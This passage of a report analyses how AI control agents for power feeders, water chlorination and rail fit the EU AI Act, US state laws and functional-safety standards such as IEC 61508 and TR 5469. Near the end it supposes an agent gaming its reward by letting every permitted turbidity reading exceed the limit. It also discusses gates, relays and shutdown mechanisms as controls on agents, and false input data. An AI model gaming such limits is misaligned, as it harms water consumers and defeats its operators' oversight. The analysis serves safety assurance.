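The company's wording also matters, because a system's intended purpose is whatever its provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The feeder's safety case opens by claiming that the agent keeps every house between 0.95 and 1.05 pu, which sounds like a protective purpose. If the company wrote instead that the agent shares out the export while the gate protects the voltage, the same software would look like an optimiser. The second test limits what a company can gain by rewording the purpose.

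The chlorine agent is a much clearer case. Its purpose is to kill microbes, and its failure could make a town ill. The binding definition covers people's health, and it outranks the draft, whose emphasis on physical integrity fits this agent poorly because untreated water does not damage a pipe. The agent would very likely be high-risk at a water company that its government has identified as critical.

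The final guidelines may resolve some of these doubts, but they do not seem to have appeared yet. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated 12 November, still refers to the draft. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance tools, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### Human approval and linked agents

The European Commission says that only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and that the human oversight the Act requires of high-risk systems does not exempt them from that class. An agent that needs an engineer's approval is therefore in the same class as one that acts alone if both have the same protective purpose.

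A narrow exemption covers systems that perform a minor procedural task, prepare material for a human assessment, improve finished human work, or look for patterns in past decisions. Systems that profile people do not qualify. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons, and adding a person to the process is not enough to qualify.

In practice, a tool's degree of authority still matters. The draft excludes the outage-warning tool partly because the tool does not act on its own and only gives the operator more options. An advisory tool may therefore fall outside the definition of a safety component. A company could be tempted to describe its agent as advisory even though its engineers approve everything it proposes within four seconds.

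Companies also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. The draft treats AI components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, including agents that coordinate through linked actions. If one model forecasts demand at the water works, a second chooses the chlorine dose and a third checks it, the forecasting model would not be exempt just because it never sends a command. This fits how hazards arise, since a bad forecast can cause a bad dose.

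It is less clear how the principle applies to agents that never communicate. The feeder agents that overloaded a shared transformer affected one another only by using up its spare capacity. They had no joint purpose, so an assessor could reasonably treat each as a separate system and miss the danger of their combined load.

### Who has to do what

A provider is generally the organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed, and a deployer is the one that uses it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the provider has most of the duties, and must carry them out during development instead of assembling the paperwork afterwards. If the feeder agent were high-risk, much of its safety case would be useful evidence:

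| Duty under the Act | Who has it | Evidence from the feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Provider | The hazard analysis and the answers to defeaters |
| Check the quality of the data, including for bias | Provider | Records that cover every season and every owner |
| Show accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | Tests of the agent and gate with wrong or false data |
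| Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Provider | The stored cap of 8 kW and the trials of it |
| Assign competent people to oversee it | Deployer | Results from planted proposals and days of manual control |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Both | The record of each 15-minute decision |
| Monitor the system in service | Both | The safety performance indicators |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a solar feeder. A company that kept logs only that long could delete its June records in December, before it had another summer to compare them with.

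The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. They must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days after they or the deployer become aware of it. A similar limit would have led to earlier notice in the Medicare case, where OpenAI notified the Australian government only in the month after it learned of the breach. But a company could argue that a power cut that ended the next morning was not "irreversible".

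Under the AI Act, the provider of an infrastructure system assesses its own system, declares that it conforms, adds the CE mark and registers it. The Act requires outside assessors for some biometric systems but not for those in the infrastructure category. In the nuclear and offshore regimes, by contrast, a regulator examines the safety case and can refuse it. A declaration of conformity under the Act is therefore weaker evidence than a regulator's acceptance.

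A network company can also become a provider without developing a model, if it gives a general-purpose language model a high-risk job such as deciding when to shut down part of a grid. The provider's duties then pass to the company. In July, the European Union gave such companies a right to the original supplier's help, including technical documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. They do not have this right if the supplier has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

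One sentence in a supplier's terms could therefore leave the company responsible for a model it cannot examine. Another provision requires a written agreement on information and access with anyone who supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system. The company should negotiate that agreement before it builds the agent, while it can still choose another supplier.

According to the European Commission, a supplier that presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, has in effect offered it for those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the system running a power grid.

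### The date of 2 December 2027

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally set. For AI in regulated products, including railway products, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to have met the matching duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. This could be a problem, because until the others are ready, a provider has to show compliance in its own way. A well-built safety case is a reasonable start.

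If the company puts its agent into service on 1 December 2027, before the deadline, the high-risk duties apply only if it later significantly changes the design. The European Union applies this exemption to each type and model, so the company could install more copies of the unchanged agent on hundreds of feeders after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

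This rule gives companies a reason to keep an old design. Retraining on new data might not count as a significant change, but a new reward function or a new kind of sensor input could, even if it made the agent safer. An operator that postpones an improvement for this reason should have to explain the delay in its safety case.

Every provider and deployer must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, whether or not the system is high-risk, though the law doesn't set a level that each person must reach. By 2 August 2027, each EU country must also be running a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under an authority's supervision. A network company could use one for the feeder trial and hear the regulator's objections before installing anything permanently.

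### Advice from nine security agencies

The principles that CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025 apply to operational technology directly, so they don't depend on what counts as a safety component. They are advice, and a company breaks no law by ignoring them. There are four:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
- Consider whether AI is the right tool for the task, and what it means for data, suppliers and later maintenance.
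- Set up governance and assurance, which includes testing models continuously and fitting AI into existing security rules.
- Build in oversight and safe failure, and include AI in the plans for responding to incidents.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI that actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions. The feeder's design is already consistent with that warning, because the voltage claim relies on the gate and would hold with any agent.

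The feeder agent does not follow the first recommendation once it acts alone. The company's best defence is that engineers could not properly review so many sets of limits. The company can also show that people approve the slower decisions, such as raising the gate's ceiling, and that the agent's authority is narrow. Saying that the guidance is voluntary would be a poor answer, because a regulator or a court could later ask why the company ignored the advice of nine security agencies.

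Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, issued in January 2026, covers agents in general. It recommends restricting an agent's tools and data from the start and defining the points at which a person must approve its actions. The framework is voluntary and written mainly for ordinary businesses, so it contains little about operating details such as voltages or chlorine levels, but its advice to restrict tools and data suits a control room well.

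### From NIST's framework to a Montana statute

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. It organises the work into four functions: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A profile adapts these functions to one setting, and in April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The note describes a planned document, so it does not yet give operators anything to comply with.

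The framework can still gain legal force when a statute refers to it, as happened in Montana. The original version of the state's Right to Compute Act would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a fallback plan every year.

The version enacted in 2025 is much weaker. It requires the operator to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, and to consider NIST's framework or another recognised one. A plan written to meet federal requirements is enough.

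For the feeder, the original wording would have legally required the stored cap or something like it. Under the enacted wording, the agent could start work before the policy exists, which is the wrong order for a safety case because its main benefit comes from changes people make while preparing it. A shutdown mechanism may still come in indirectly, because NIST's framework calls for ways to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves contrary to its intended use. But the operator only has to consider that advice, which is much easier than testing a shutdown switch.

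California's SB 833, a 2025 bill, went further than either version. One draft would have required state agencies, but not private utilities, to have a person monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve each action before the system carried it out. An agency with a thousand feeders could comply only by approving actions without reading them or by giving up agents for fast, routine work. Approving a list of permitted actions each morning would be more realistic, but it might not satisfy a rule that requires approval of each action. A bill creates no duty unless it becomes law, so an operator should check its current status before relying on it.

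Britain's contribution, the indicators that RAND Europe and the AI Security Institute are developing, is research and places no duty on an operator.

### Fair treatment

Most of these instruments deal with physical safety and cyberattacks. They have much less to say about who gets the export or who loses power:

| Instrument | Legal force | Fair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Requires checks for discriminatory bias, but has no rule for sharing a service |
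| European Commission's draft guidelines | Advice | Exclude parts that only prevent non-physical harm |
| Nine agencies' principles | Advice | Address only safety and security |
| NIST's framework | Advice | Includes fairness and the management of harmful bias |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Binding | Only through the framework an operator considers |
| California's SB 833 | A bill | Requires human oversight, with no rule for sharing |

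The AI Act's protection against discrimination would help if an agent gave worse limits to people of a particular ethnic origin. But living at the far end of a cable is not a protected characteristic, so an agent that allocated nothing to the owner there could still pass the check for bias.

The Act also weakens the position of the people affected by making two exceptions for infrastructure. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must normally assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, but systems in the infrastructure category are exempt. People can normally demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them and rests on a high-risk system, but this right doesn't cover infrastructure systems either. The Act still requires that people be told when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

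A separate module that only enforces each owner's minimum of 15 kW would not be a safety component either, because the European Commission says that a component designed solely to prevent an infringement of rights does not count. A fault in that module could cost the far owner a summer's income, and the high-risk rules would not apply. The far owner would have to rely on the network company's licence and the energy regulator's sharing rule, which apply whether or not the company uses AI.

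## Safety rules that apply to any control software

Most safety rules for control equipment predate learned controllers and apply whatever software the equipment runs. The most general is IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that protect people from dangerous machinery. Several industries have their own versions of it. A company may have to follow IEC 61508 because a contract requires it or a regulator considers it good practice, even where no law mentions it.

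### Safety functions and integrity levels

A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular dangerous event threatens. At the water works, if the chlorine in the treatment tank leaves the range of 0.8 to 4 mg/L, a safety function might take control of the pump from the agent within five minutes and set a fixed dose of 3.4 mg/L. A separate chlorine analyser and a relay could do this without any AI. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly.

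The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function's level limits its rate of dangerous failures if it works continuously or is needed more than once a year, and otherwise limits the chance that it fails when needed.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
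| 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers choose a safety function's integrity level according to how much the function has to reduce the risk. The level applies to the whole function, from sensor to pump, so a certificate for one component does not show that the function meets it.

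Regular tests matter because a device that seldom acts can fail without anyone noticing. If such failures occur at a rate $\lambda$ per hour and engineers test the device every $T$ hours, the chance that it has failed when needed is about $\lambda T/2$. For a relay and analyser that together fail once in a million hours, that chance is about 1 in 230 with yearly tests and about 1 in 900 with tests every three months.

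Dangerous faults in software are mistakes that were there from the start, not the result of wear. Engineers call them systematic failures. Nobody can measure a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour by testing a program, so the standard requires stricter development methods at higher levels.

### Why learned software fits the standard badly

Those methods assume that engineers write down what the software must do, design it to match and test each requirement. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from two international standards bodies, explains why this approach fails for learned software. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text. The report says that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. IEC 61508 lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4.

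The first difficulty is that training data replaces the written specification. In ordinary dosing software, an engineer can point to the line of code that raises the dose in warm weather and to the requirement behind it. A learned controller is trained on thousands of past readings, none of which is a requirement that a tester can check.

Corrections also interfere with one another. Suppose the chlorine agent adds too little chlorine in summer and the company retrains it with more summer data. The new data may also change how the agent responds to contamination, so the company has to repeat tests the agent had already passed. In ordinary software, engineers usually design each protection so that they can test it separately.

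Testers of ordinary software can also measure how much of the program their tests have run, and the parts of the program correspond roughly to the parts of the problem. A neural network mostly lacks this correspondence, so a test can use every unit in the network without covering a condition such as heavy rain.

These objections apply to the learned model, but not to all the software around it. TR 5469 treats the libraries and machine code that run a neural network as ordinary software, which engineers can review under existing standards. The same may be true of a small model whose parameters people can understand. The hard case is a model too complex for anyone to analyse, such as any large language model.

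### What the AI standards propose

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their influence on a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions inside the safety system | A neural network decides when to take the pump away from the agent |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making such decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the analyser |
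| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A model suggests settings or test cases |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The agent's bad doses determine how often the relay has to act |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of separation and control of its behaviour | A model on another computer writes the monthly report |

It then sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards cover Class I fully. Class II needs extra methods, such as more testing or monitoring. For Class III, nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods, so the report offers no route to approval at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes.

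Under the scheme, a model can keep learning during operation only at level D. A product that adapts after installation, like the one RL Core sells to water companies, would therefore need very good separation from the safety system.

For Class II, the report proposes dividing the work into acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. For each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the results. They then have to show, possibly in a safety case, that these criteria together meet an overall standard of acceptable risk. However, the report gives few numbers for deciding when a neural network is good enough.

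ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024 and still current in August 2026, is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. No part appears to have reached final publication, so a supplier that claims compliance with TS 22440 is probably referring to a draft.

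### Moving the proof outside the agent

Both documents also cover the reverse arrangement, in which conventional equipment protects people from a system that AI controls. The run-time gates described earlier are one example. A relay at the water works is another, and it divides the burden of proof in the same way as the feeder's gate.

Suppose a water company decides that a dangerous dose may reach the town at most once in 1,000 years. Without separate protection, the agent has to meet this target alone. The company could not show this from one site's record, because the earlier failure-rate calculation requires about 3,000 years without a failure.

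If the company adds the analyser and relay, and they fail at most once in every 500 times they are needed, the agent can set a dangerous dose up to once every two years. Six years without a dangerous dose at a single works, or about seven months at ten similar works, would support the claim that the agent stays within that limit. The company also has to test the relay more than once a year, because yearly testing gave a failure rate of 1 in 230, which is too high.

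As with the gate, the 1 in 500 figure is meaningless if the agent and the relay share a faulty analyser. The risk also depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent drifts and needs the relay four times a year, the same relay will let a dangerous dose through about once in 125 years.

For this reason, the agent is at level C, and a language model in the same job could not be approved under TR 5469. The company could try to argue for level D by building protection whose own failure rate meets the target no matter how often the agent makes mistakes. That protection would have to be about nine times as reliable as the relay and analyser above, which fail once in a million hours.

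IEC 61508 puts safe design ahead of protective devices. If the flow through the works is steady, a pump that can add no more than 4 mg/L removes the danger of an overdose without any software. At its maximum dose, this pump would still leave 2 mg/L in the earlier contamination, which used up 2 mg/L. A safety case for an elaborate gate should explain why the company did not buy the smaller pump.

### Nuclear power: convince the regulator first

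Regulators differ in who has to prove what, and when:

| Sector | Who must prove it | What they must prove | To whom, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (Britain) | The site's licence holder | It has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable | The regulator, before operation and before important changes |
| Rail (EU) | The company proposing a significant change | It has identified the hazards and controlled the risks | An independent assessor, before the change |
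| Electricity (US bulk grid) | The grid company | It follows each applicable standard | Auditors, mostly after the event |
| Drinking water (US) | The water supplier | The water meets the limits | The state or federal regulator, through continuing measurements |

One of the 36 standard conditions in a British nuclear site licence requires the operator to classify every modification by its importance to safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require the operator to get its agreement before making the most important modifications. Retraining a controller would count as a modification. For software in a safety system, ONR expects evidence that the developers followed good practice throughout and that independent people have checked the finished product. The first kind of evidence is hard to provide for a learned controller, for the reasons above.

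*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) applies this approach to AI. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote it jointly. Licence holders have good reason to consider it, although it is neither a set of requirements nor official guidance.

The paper sorts AI into four regions by its autonomy and the consequences of failure. In the most demanding region, failure could seriously affect safety and people have no time to check the output, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage. The regulators recommend the simplest suitable technology and suggest using conventional systems to restrict the AI's outputs to a range that is always safe.

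Their reason is that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". This is a little too strong, because a long trial can put an upper limit on the failure rate, though that limit would be far too high for a reactor's protection system.

The paper also shows how an agent with no safety role can weaken a safety system. An AI tool that cuts maintenance on a turbine could make the turbine shut down more often, and each shutdown could trigger the reactor's protection system. The chlorine agent that needs its relay four times a year has the same effect.

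The regulators do not propose a ban on AI. If a robot takes over hazardous work in a sealed glove box, they think the lower radiation dose to workers may outweigh a negligible risk that the robot damages the box. But they consider AI very hard to justify at present where failure would be very serious and no conventional system could intervene.

### Rail: an independent assessor

The European railway standard EN 50126 covers reliability, availability, maintainability and safety together, from the first concept until the railway retires the equipment. Related standards cover signalling software and the safety case for signalling equipment. EU law adds a common method for assessing risk. When a change is significant, the company proposing it must have an independent body check how the company identified the hazards and controlled the risks.

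The company decides whether a change is significant by considering its novelty, its complexity, the consequences of failure, and how easily staff can monitor or reverse it. It must also consider the combined effect of recent changes that seemed insignificant individually. This rule is useful for learned software because twenty small retrainings can together produce a very different controller.

The company can justify the remaining risk by following an accepted code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk directly. No established code covers dispatchers built with machine learning. A comparison with the current control room is more promising, but the company would have to know how often its human dispatchers make dangerous mistakes.

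Signalling interlocking, which engineers typically build to safety integrity level 4, blocks conflicting routes whoever requests them, so a learned dispatcher can delay trains without causing a collision. But the interlocking would not stop the dispatcher from holding a train in a tunnel that is filling with smoke, because no routes conflict. The assessor should therefore ask for a list of dangers that the dispatcher could cause using only commands that the interlocking permits.

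### Electricity: follow the standards and face an audit

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the bulk grid, which become mandatory once a federal regulator approves them. Violations can lead to large fines. Some standards concern results, such as the rule that a company that exceeds certain critical limits must bring the grid back within them in at most 30 minutes. Others concern people and computers. Control-room operators need a certificate, companies must record changes to critical systems, and staff need training and a background check before they get access.

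A company could satisfy these rules without showing how often its agent would choose a dangerous action. NERC has also published papers on AI in real-time operations, but they are only advisory.

The access rules are written for vetted people, so it is unclear how they apply to an agent that has a password and does the same work. An opinion article on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, argues that NERC should never treat an agent as a vetted employee, because nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in it. The article concludes that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk grid, but that staff may use AI in other ways.

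The first point is right, since a background check provides no evidence about software, but the argument doesn't fully support the conclusion. A small learned controller that can only choose a number within a proven range is much easier to audit than a language model, and the company can audit the gate in either case. The conclusion seems sound for an agent with broad access and no gate.

NERC's standards generally exclude local distribution, so they would not apply to the feeder even if it were in the United States. Yet a bad update that switched off 75 MW of solar power on a thousand feeders would affect the bulk grid. Auditors could find that every company covered by the standards had complied, and still miss the cause.

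### Water: measure what comes out

Drinking-water law mainly regulates the quality of the water. At many American plants that filter river or lake water, cloudiness after filtering must be no more than 0.3 turbidity units in at least 95% of a month's readings, and never more than 1 unit. Chlorine in the water entering the mains must not stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. These limits are meant to protect people whatever goes wrong, and they apply whether a person, a simple timer or a learned agent sets the dose.

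These rules rely on tests that detect harm late, or they leave gaps. A standard test for *E. coli* takes about a day, by which time people have drunk the water. A plant that measures cloudiness every four hours takes 180 readings in a 30-day month, and the rules allow nine of them to exceed 0.3 NTU. An agent rewarded for using fewer chemicals could learn to let all nine exceed that limit.

The rules on control software are much less extensive. Since 2018, American water suppliers serving more than 3,300 people have had to assess risks to their electronic systems and certify to the federal government that they did. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections of water systems, but withdrew the plan after several states and water associations sued. None of this sets an integrity level for a dosing controller, so a water company that wants a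 convincing case for its agent has to borrow a method from another industry. IEC 61508 is the obvious choice.

### Protection against attackers

Failure rates can describe parts that wear out, but not attackers, who choose when to attack. IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control, instead defines four security levels by the type of threat. Level 1 covers accidental misuse, and level 4 covers skilled, well-funded groups. Security level 4 is unrelated to safety integrity level 4. Engineers using the series divide a plant into zones and control the connections between them. On the feeder, the independent meter should be in a different zone from the solar data, so that one break-in cannot falsify both.

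TR 5469 separates attacks that disrupt the software from inputs that make a correctly running model give a wrong answer. Standards such as IEC 62443 deal with the first kind but are not sufficient for the second. Xia's false solar data belongs mainly to the second kind, because every program ran as intended. Separate zones would make the data harder to falsify, but the gate still needs its own check on the voltage.

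The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), a newer proposal available on the research paper library SSRN, tries to bring the security and AI rules together for electricity. The Center for International AI Governance and Innovation, whose founder helped develop the framework, says it maps to NERC's security standards, IEC 62443 and NIST's AI framework, among others. This could spare a company from repeating the same work for several auditors. But a measure that matches three standards does not necessarily reduce risk, and a company could satisfy all three without discovering that its gate and agent share a faulty network map.

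### What the protection leaves out

Functional safety deals with harm, which IEC 61508 defines as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Poor service, high costs and unfair allocation usually don't count as harm. If the chlorine agent keeps the water at 3.9 mg/L all year, the relay never acts because the water is within its limits, but customers complain about the taste and the company pays for chlorine it did not need.

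An integrity level also places no limit on how often a safety function acts unnecessarily. On the feeder, a gate that holds everyone to the 8 kW cap whenever there is any doubt about safety could have an excellent safety record and cost the owners most of their summer income. The rail standard goes further than IEC 61508 here, because it covers availability as well as safety. But high overall availability can still leave some passengers badly served, since a railway can run 99% of its trains and cancel the rest on the same branch line every day.

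A voltage gate also doesn't check whether export limits are fair, and the separate check on each owner's 15 kW minimum would still approve many sets of limits that break the regulator's sharing rule. Conventional protection can therefore remove most of what the company would otherwise have to prove about the agent's effect on voltage, but the company still has to test the agent itself for every promise about how export capacity is divided among owners.
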